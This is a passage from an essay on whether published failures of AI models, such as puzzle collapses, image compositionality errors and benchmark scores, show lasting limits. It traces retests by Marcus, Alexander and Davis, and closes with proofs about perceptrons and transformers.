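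- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at about eight disks, which take 255 moves. Near that point the reasoning models also started to write less working, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help, as one of the researchers had told Marcus.

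Small error rates matter more in longer puzzles. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. A model that follows the right method but occasionally slips could therefore show a steep drop in success as disks are added. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks and made its first error before move 50 with 12. If its slip rate were constant, the first error would tend to come at about the same move in both.

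Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing on puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also pointed to limits on output. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and about 82,000 with 13, which is more than the 64,000 that some of the models could write.

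Lawsen acknowledged that the output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, but argued that models choose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They usually got it right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could produce the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could carry it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that would have appeared many times in their training data.

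*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly. For River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable puzzles. The model solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

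So the zero scores for six or more pairs in River Crossing were not evidence about the models' abilities, and length alone did not make the models fail. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger evidence. The models of mid-2025 could state the procedure but could not dependably follow it for hundreds of steps on their own. That is a real limit, though much narrower than an inability to reason.

### An ability that appears only sometimes

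Critics can accept that many failures occur on tasks a system is able to do and still think the failures matter. Users see how a system performs under ordinary conditions, and they seldom know which prompt would get its best answer. *The Carwash Test*, which put a version of the question to dozens of systems in spring 2026, counted only the first answer in a new chat, with no follow-up such as "are you sure?". The project's stated reason was that most deployed systems get no second turn.

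Jo's own work supports the critics. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried the four-step instructions on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same steps into the prompt for a working interview-coaching product. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, and in two versions of it the score fell to 0% and 30%. Jo attributes the drop to lines such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In one response, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained why the car had to be there.

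Two measures express the difference between capability and reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. A model that answers the car wash question correctly 70% of the time, as GPT-5 did, is almost certain to be right at least once in ten attempts, but has less than a 3% chance of being right in all ten. A mathematician who can check proofs needs only one good attempt, but a company whose system answers customers unsupervised needs nearly every answer to be good.

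Standard benchmarks measure the second quantity poorly. Developers usually retire a benchmark once leading models score 90% to 95%, because they assume that most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on samples from 15 older benchmarks of skills such as school mathematics, logic and reading. They inspected every question that at least one leading model had got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. The assumption was partly true. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the models' errors on one set of arithmetic problems, 48% on GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school problems, and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

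But each of the 24 models tested, all released by January 2025, made genuine errors on at least one benchmark. OpenAI's o1, the best overall, missed 2 of 274 grade-school problems and 5 of 195 pronoun questions. Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen and found that "it got full of ink", because they took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

Some of these errors followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro could work out the correct order in its reasoning and then answer with the wrong event. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would calculate that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses and then round up to 738. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Both models had done the hard part of the problem,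 but a user would still have received a wrong answer.

A 2026 successor, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and that reliability had improved less than capability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Newer models did break rules less often and were generally better at judging how likely they were to be right. The evidence is still thin, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation.

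As with the strawberry miscount, unreliability today supports a warning about current systems more easily than a forecast about future ones. Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer mistakes on their cleaned benchmarks, and the score on Jo's short four-step prompt rose from 85% to 100% with a different model. The critics' longer-term case depends on agents continuing to improve at the slower rate.

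### How to tell a masked ability from a missing one

Test conditions can greatly affect the results of even the newest models. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) asked four general-purpose models to drive a real Toyota Corolla around traffic cones in a parking lot, using camera images and commands for steering and speed. Whether a model agreed to drive depended on how the researchers described the task and on the format of the feedback from the controls. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, so an observer who saw one attempt by each model would have concluded that none of them could do it.

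The easiest check is to reword the question. If a model fails one wording but passes others that ask for the same thing, it probably has the ability. The new wording must not state the step the model missed, since that would make the question easier. The test should also include cases where the tempting answer is right, such as walking to the car wash to buy a gift card. Otherwise, a model could pass by always rejecting the tempting answer.

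More thinking time should help if the model answered too hastily. According to an IBM scientist, the models that failed the car wash question were typically small or had their thinking mode switched off. But some models built to reason also failed in Wunderlich's test, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which was right in two of ten tries. Allowing more thinking also makes no difference if the model doesn't use it, as happened near the collapse in the Apple study. The check therefore has to record how much working the model did.

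A model that can write a program to solve Tower of Hanoi may still be unable to list the moves itself, just as someone with a calculator may be bad at long division. Someone studying how models work will want to know about the unaided skill. For a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, the result with tools is usually the relevant one, since the systems people use increasingly have them. Dismissing that result because a person would have done the puzzle by hand would be an example of the second mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe.

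Repeated runs distinguish an occasional slip from a consistent failure. Reading some of the answers also helps, because a faulty scoring method can make an ability seem to be missing. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive", could not classify answers that discussed both, and reported 0% for every version of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that an AI grader informed of the hidden requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions where the requirement did not apply.

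People and models should be compared under the same conditions. The 71.5% in Wunderlich's survey came from people pressing one of two buttons, while the 96% in Li and colleagues' study came from trained raters answering a selected set of questions. The survey is the fairer comparison for a model that must answer immediately, and the raters' score is a closer match for a model that can reason before answering.

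## What happened to published failures when newer models arrived

Anyone can retest a recorded failure by putting the same question to later systems. Gary Marcus, often with Ernest Davis, has made this easy by publishing lists of failures. Others have rerun the lists, and one blog reader bet money on how long a failure would last.

### Fifteen prompts

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2 had failed. Models of that period mostly continued text that a user had begun, rather than answering questions. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then the addition of another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and that a broken water bottle left behind a few drops of beer. Marcus concluded that a system could not gain a reliable understanding of the world from text alone, even with enormous amounts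 of data and computation, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

GPT-3 came out a few months later and did better, so Marcus and Davis published new failures that August. In one, a thirsty person with a cold added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 wrote that a lawyer with a stained suit went to court in a bathing suit.

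In June 2022, Alexander's *My Bet* tested the latest version of GPT-3 on nine of the GPT-2 prompts and six of the GPT-3 prompts. It got five of the nine right, and two more answers were doubtful. One of the doubtful answers said that a person from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Alexander thought this was a reasonable guess, because Americans who grew up speaking English rarely say they are fluent in it. When the prompt asked more plainly for the person's likely first language, GPT-3 answered English. It also got the location of some keys left in a pub wrong, but answered correctly when Alexander rewrote the prompt as a question.

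The newer version scored 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 prompts, though the retest error described earlier probably inflated that score. It earned the half point on the prompt about the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but now had an apology prepared for the judge. It failed completely only on a dialogue about buying a toy top for a boy named Jack, which Marcus and Davis had borrowed from a 1972 work.

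Alexander saw a cycle in this. A critic shows that a new model fails at something trivial and says that the task needs real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the task, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones. Alexander accepted that fixing a failure need not make a system more intelligent. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would start again if a user said "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation, and a programmer could fix that in an afternoon without making ELIZA any more intelligent. He therefore allowed that Marcus might be right that language models lack something essential, but the examples had not shown it, since bigger models soon got most of them right without whatever was supposed to be missing.

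### The examples and the weakness behind them

Marcus replied that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but that this was beside the point. The August 2020 article had sorted its failures into six groups: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. Marcus asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved any of them. On this view, more training text improves the model's guesses without teaching it how the world works, so it will still fail on some new examples. Marcus also noted that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it included the published prompts.

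Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Alexander turned down the bet because he also expected them to find many failures.

Alexander and Marcus agreed about what would happen but disagreed about what it would mean. Alexander argued that failures in models as small as GPT-2 and GPT-3 are weak evidence about models a thousand times larger, and that Marcus had not named any kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve. GPT-3, with about a hundred billion parameters, reasoned noticeably better than GPT-2, with about a billion, and a very rough equivalent for the human brain would be a hundred trillion. Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a small sample, but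 few people would conclude from her mistakes that she had no model of the world.

Soon after GPT-4 was released in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's essay gave it the same 15 prompts, with an instruction to keep the answers short. It got all 15 right. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because even a model that passed each prompt half the time would get all of them right only about once in 33,000 attempts.

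Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is harder to rule out. By 2023 the prompts had been on the web for up to three years, in widely read essays. But those essays mostly printed GPT's wrong answers, so it isn't obvious that a model would learn the right ones from them. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on corrected versions, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Another reader reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is mild evidence against memorization.

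Some failures were already out of date when they were published. In early 2025 Marcus published mistakes that the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, had made in tables of American states and Canadian provinces. Someone made the same or similar requests to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI was already selling for $20 a month, and saw none of the mistakes.

### The image bet

The first exchange between Alexander and Marcus began with an argument about AI-generated images. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw almost anything in almost any style, but it mixed up how the things in a description were related. If the prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts into a whole as the description specifies.

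Alexander expected slightly better models to fix most of this within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that the problem looked "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the $100 bet they made in June 2022. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available model five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
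- an oil painting of a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten pictures for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any dispute.

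| Date | System | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Branwen confirming the win |

Alexander first claimed to have won the bet in the second row after three months, when *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as passes. Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters to AI developers, had ten raters judge each picture. They accepted the cat but split five to five on the best llama, because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. Imagen had drawn the farmer as a robot because Google did not let it draw people, and no rater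 thought it looked like a farmer. People more easily see what a picture is supposed to show when they know the prompt and have money on the result. When Surge asked raters to describe pictures without seeing the prompts, none mentioned a bell on the llama's tail or lipstick on the fox.

The terms were generous to Alexander, since one good picture in ten was enough. A model with a random 10% chance of drawing each picture correctly would still win the bet 77% of the time. But GPT-4o far exceeded the bet's requirements, producing all five winning pictures on the first try. A model that was right half the time would do that only 3% of the time. Alexander conceded that the raters had been right to reject the earlier models, which had gotten some of the details right by luck.

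### Whether five pictures show mastery

Alexander had described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". The next day, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but objected to the word "master". He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, and that a company can always produce extra training pictures to deal with a known problem. He added that psychologists rarely infer an underlying ability from a few answers, because several different mechanisms can produce the same answer, and that inferring the whole skill from five successes assumes that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

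Marcus then tried new prompts. In one, he asked for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times running. He collected half a dozen failures of this sort in less than an hour.

By Marcus's own account, GPT-4o correctly drew a new combination, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee and a red basketball sits on the frisbee. A model that had merely memorized the answers to the bet would have failed. The stage prompt was also new, but it was much harder, with about eight separate requirements. A model that meets each one 90% of the time would meet all eight only 43% of the time. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the errors in the four pictures were similar. In the one Marcus described in detail, the errors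 were in the number of arms, heads and wheels, which suggests that the model has particular difficulty with things that have an unusual number of parts.

Alexander also found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that the comparison is shaky because the prompt stays available to the model the whole time.

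### Davis's reruns

Davis has kept the most careful record of these failures. *Don't Ride This Bike!* (Marcus and Davis, 2024) reports a November 2024 test of ChatGPT on 17 prompts about parts of objects that had given DALL-E 2 trouble two years earlier, such as a rabbit with four ears and a violin with strings but no bridge. Marcus and Davis gave ChatGPT three chances at each prompt and explained the mistakes after every wrong picture. By their count, it still failed 13. They called the improvement since 2022 slight and thought that new technology might be needed.

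Eight months later, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT the same 17 prompts again in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. Davis revised the number of failures in November from 13 to 11, and ChatGPT now got seven of those 11 right. It correctly drew a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge on the first try. The rerun included the prompts ChatGPT had passed before, so it would have shown any new failures on them, but Davis counted failures only on four prompts that had failed before and one new prompt. An airplane that was meant to have eagle's wings instead of its own had both kinds. A bicycle without wheels had a chain that did not form a loop.

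The new prompt asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Davis added it because ChatGPT had just failed to show both pedals in another picture, so ChatGPT could be expected to fail again whether or not the old prompts were in its training data. Its failure is therefore little evidence of contamination, even though contamination predicts improvement on published prompts and failure on unpublished ones. A proper test would use a batch of new prompts that are as hard as the old ones and were not chosen because they had caused trouble.

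When Marcus and Davis made their forecast in the 2024 article, they had good evidence that two years of work had barely helped, but the rerun showed that most of the failures disappeared within the next eight months. The slow progress of those two years was a poor guide to progress in the third year.

### Image models since then

One of Marcus's examples lasted longer than the others. In 2022 Google's Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed all four times to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus tried Imagen 4 in June 2025 and reported in *Image generation* that it also failed four times out of four. Imagen 4 could not draw a watch showing 3:20 either, probably because watches in advertisements nearly always show ten past ten.

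In April 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The astronaut has strange gripping toes, but the riding order is correct. This is a single picture, posted because it was funny, and a horse riding an astronaut is one of the best-known tests in the field. Still, the stack of four is much harder than the original two-figure request.

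Simple failures were still easy to find in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Keleher, in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asks every new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. Images 2.0 came closer than any earlier one because it removed a leg, but it removed the wrong one. When asked to correct this, it drew a spider with five legs. In August 2026, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* reported that AI systems still could not label diagrams, after a map made with OpenAI's tools appeared in a presentation.

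In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus found that a labelled bicycle looked better than earlier ones, but its large rear gear was labelled as the rear brake. A tandem with a luggage rack had many more errors. Marcus acknowledged that the average person couldn't draw such a diagram either, and relied instead on what a mechanic or racing cyclist would notice. This standard differs from the one in 2020, when the failures involved adding one trophy to two. The spider request, however, is one any child would understand.

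Larger tests gave similar results. Li et al. (2026), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, tested 38 image models on 1,080 prompts, using about 13,500 yes-or-no questions to check the details. The models still had trouble when a scene combined many elements, and did worse when they had to infer something the prompt left unsaid. Among the critics, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that scaling alone cannot repair these failures, partly because training data almost never state what a picture does not contain, and partly because the way these models process information is badly suited to strict logic. The violin without a bridge shows that models can sometimes leave a part out, but not that they can do so dependably.

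OpenAI has since released another image model, which it describes as faster and better at precise edits (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). According to the announcement, people make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's products. If one in a thousand had an absurd mistake, people would have 4 million new examples to choose from every week.

### A test that models passed without settling the question

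The dispute over "master" had a precedent involving Davis. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, the Winograd schema challenge, which he then developed with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. It uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". A reader knows that "it" means the trophy in the first and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a program seemed to need some knowledge of trophies and suitcases.

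In the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest, the best program got 58% of the questions right, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences scored over 90%. Davis, Marcus and three colleagues later titled their history of the challenge "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge". Few researchers took these scores to mean that machines now had common sense. In 2020, GPT-3 wrote that people died from drinking grape juice, and in 2025 Vendrow and colleagues found that leading models still made mistakes on a sentence of the same type as those in the challenge, about a pen and a cup of coffee.

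Researchers suspected that models had learned which words tend to go together, so they built a much larger set, WinoGrande, and filtered out sentences that could be solved by word association. The best models scored at most 79% on it, against 94% for people. The WinoGrande paper asks whether language models had really acquired common sense or whether people were overestimating them, and *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) asks the same about reasoning in general.

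This episode is awkward for both sides. Enthusiasts cannot treat a pass as proof of the ability the test was meant to measure. But if the sceptics are right that the models passed without common sense, then a lack of common sense was not what kept the programs of 2016 from scoring well. In that case, the low scores were fair evidence that those programs lacked common sense, because a program with it would have passed, but poor evidence of how long programs would go on failing, because there was another way to pass.

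### From single prompts to benchmarks

Lists of prompts are small and people remember the famous ones, so benchmarks give a broader record. Deveci and Ataman collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' results. By their 2025 count, at least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025, and the two older ones both test video understanding.

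Tests seem to go from hard to easy within about two years. Part of this pattern comes from how people build and use tests. New benchmarks look unbeaten because nobody launches one that current models already pass. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report, and Deveci and Ataman noticed that they tend to stop reporting one after doing well on it. Gains also don't always carry over to a harder test of the same kind of reasoning. Scores often fall, either because the new test is harder or because contamination had inflated scores on the old one.

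In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. They calculated the uncertainty from the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating.

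Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. On a test with 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which the study classes as high. With 10,000 questions it is 0.48, because a larger test can distinguish models with closer scores. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

That figure does not mean that models had solved 29 of the tests. If the best model scored 12% and the fifth-best 10% on 400 questions, the index would be 0.96, even though every model was failing badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new kind of model can end it. They also warn that similar scores, even near the top of the scale, may occur because the test is too coarse to show the remaining differences between models.

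Their results also complicate the argument about contamination. Secret benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although they should be less saturated if leaked questions are the main reason that scores rise. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were secret. Among benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

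### ARC-AGI

Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles manageable, but for years language models did very badly on them.

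*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the harder second version of ARC-AGI. That summer Marcus cited the poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, including its section on compositionality, as further evidence that GPT-4o's success with the five pictures did not amount to mastery. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at launch, people could solve all of the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. This was about as strong as showcase failures get, because the test was new and systematic and its makers had checked it on people. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the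 standard one. ARC Prize verified these results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points, which is another case of an ability that depends on test conditions. Either score is enough to refute a forecast, based on the March scores, that models of this generation would make no progress on such tasks.

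### Two predictions with different records

Predictions that later systems would repeat these failures would usually have been wrong. Failures on the 15 text prompts lasted three years at most, those on the pictures in the bet lasted three years, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to at least 70% in less than a year. The exact rate at which failures get fixed can't be calculated, because people mostly retest the famous ones and are more eager to publish surprising results. But critics had picked many of these examples because they seemed to reveal something deep, so they should have lasted longer than the average failure. Failures involving labelled diagrams and objects with missing or extra parts have been the most persistent so far.

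The much weaker prediction that people would still be able to find some failure has come true every time. It held for GPT-2, which could not work out that two trophies plus one makes three, and it holds for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because it is true of any imperfect system, it doesn't indicate how capable the next one will be.

A failure found by searching becomes informative when someone states how hard the search was. Marcus came close to making this point in 2022, when he allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer blunders per attempt and might take three paragraphs to break instead of one. If critics recorded the number of tries, the length of the prompt and how obvious the mistake was, a steady rise in the effort needed would be evidence against their view, and no rise would be strong evidence for it. The effort has clearly risen for text, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's 98% on Kelly and colleagues' questions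 modelled on viral failures. It has risen less for pictures, and one sentence about a spider was still enough to cause a failure in 2026.

Marcus's latest prediction comes close to this form. He expects that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find failures of compositionality like the half-dozen from 2025, which took less than an hour to collect and which a teenager could see. With a year to go, the spider and the bicycle suggest that he may well be right. Marcus attributes such failures to limitations inherent in language models, but finding more of them would not establish that cause. Alexander, who thinks that scaling may well be enough, also expected in 2022 that there would always be failures to find. Support for Marcus's explanation would have to come from a failure that someone had predicted from the way the models work, and that persisted in larger models of the same kind.

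## When a failure does mark a lasting limit

Critics such as Marcus attribute the failures they list to a general weakness of language models, but a list cannot show that the next model will share the weakness. A failure is much stronger evidence of a lasting limit if someone can explain why the method must produce it. The explanation also restricts the conclusion to systems with the features that cause the failure, since systems without them may not fail.

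*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The trigram models of the 1980s predicted each word from the two words before it. If such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with either "her mind" or "his mind", it must treat the two sentences identically, because the last two words of both are "out of". It will therefore be wrong at least half the time. No amount of training can change this, but the limit is specific to the method, and a model that uses enough context to include "She" or "He" doesn't have it.

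### What a single-layer perceptron cannot do

The most famous proof of this kind concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron assigns each input a number called a weight. It adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights and the threshold after mistakes.

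This machine cannot compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four cases require the following:

- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so t ≥ 0.
- With only the first input on, the answer should be "yes", so a > t.
- With only the second input on, the answer should be "yes", so b > t.
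- With both on, the answer should be "no", so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third requirements gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth requirement. No weights satisfy all four requirements, so training can never find any that do.

Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output removes the limit. This unit can be set to switch on only when both inputs are on, for example by giving each input a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 1.5. The output unit then weights each input by 1 and the hidden unit by −2, with a threshold of 0.5.

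| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | no |

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied perceptrons that process a picture through many detectors and add up the detectors' outputs. They proved that at least one detector has to cover every point in the picture for the perceptron to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, which is XOR for many inputs. They also proved that no perceptron whose detectors each cover only a small patch can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

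The second proof needs only four long figures. The first is in separate pieces. A change at its left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at its right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in pieces again. No detector covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever happens at the other end. If each change alone lifts the total over the threshold, both together lift it higher, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected. This is the XOR argument again, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

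These theorems apply to one kind of machine. The same book shows that the connectedness problem is easy for a machine that works in sequence. Liu (2023) explains in *Reading Perceptrons* that a small robot moving around the picture can solve it while remembering only two positions. Rosenblatt and others also knew that single-layer machines were limited and that more layers would help, but they had no good way to train the extra layers. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic on that point, but they based this only on what they called an intuitive judgement.

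Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that he and Minsky had "really demonstrated something much less than this", and that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer machines were central to the approach. By then researchers were training networks with hidden layers by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Papert describes one such network that learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training, and asks whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. Today's language models come from the same line of research.

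The theorems were right, but the forecast that many people drew from them was wrong. An online comment posted under Minsky's name says that backpropagation refutes none of the book's theorems, because they are about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. But the comment also claims, without a proof, that a network could recognize connectedness only if it had roughly as many layers as the picture has points. This is far too pessimistic, because a network can first work out which points are neighbours, then which are joined by paths of up to two steps, then four, then eight. For a picture of 10,000 points, 14 doublings are enough. The network would need a huge number of units, but far fewer than 10,000 layers.

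### What a transformer can compute without writing anything down

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and similar proofs apply to them. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every list, using information from other tokens. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of updating before it produces its next token, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

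Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why researchers compare transformers to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can do a great deal at once but has little room for long chains of dependent steps. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), such circuits can closely approximate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers immediately. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory about how much computation problems need, such a transformer cannot tell in general whether two points in a network are connected, a problem related to the one that perceptrons could not solve.

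Another example is keeping track of five cups while someone repeatedly rearranges them. Each rearrangement is simple, but its effect depends on all the earlier ones. A transformer probably cannot track a long enough sequence if it has to give the final order immediately, though this conclusion also rests on an assumption that most specialists accept.

A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. After each rearrangement it writes the current order of the cups, and then it needs only that line and the next rearrangement. Every token it writes gives it another pass through all its layers, with its earlier results available to read. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) prove how much this adds. For an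 input of n tokens, the main results are:

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what circuits with a fixed number of layers can |
| About log n | Only a little more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Anything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

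Transformers can also get around the limit without writing out steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes transformers that send their numbers through the same layers repeatedly before answering. In theory, these can do whatever written steps allow, with as many repetitions as there would be steps, as long as the steps involve no randomness.

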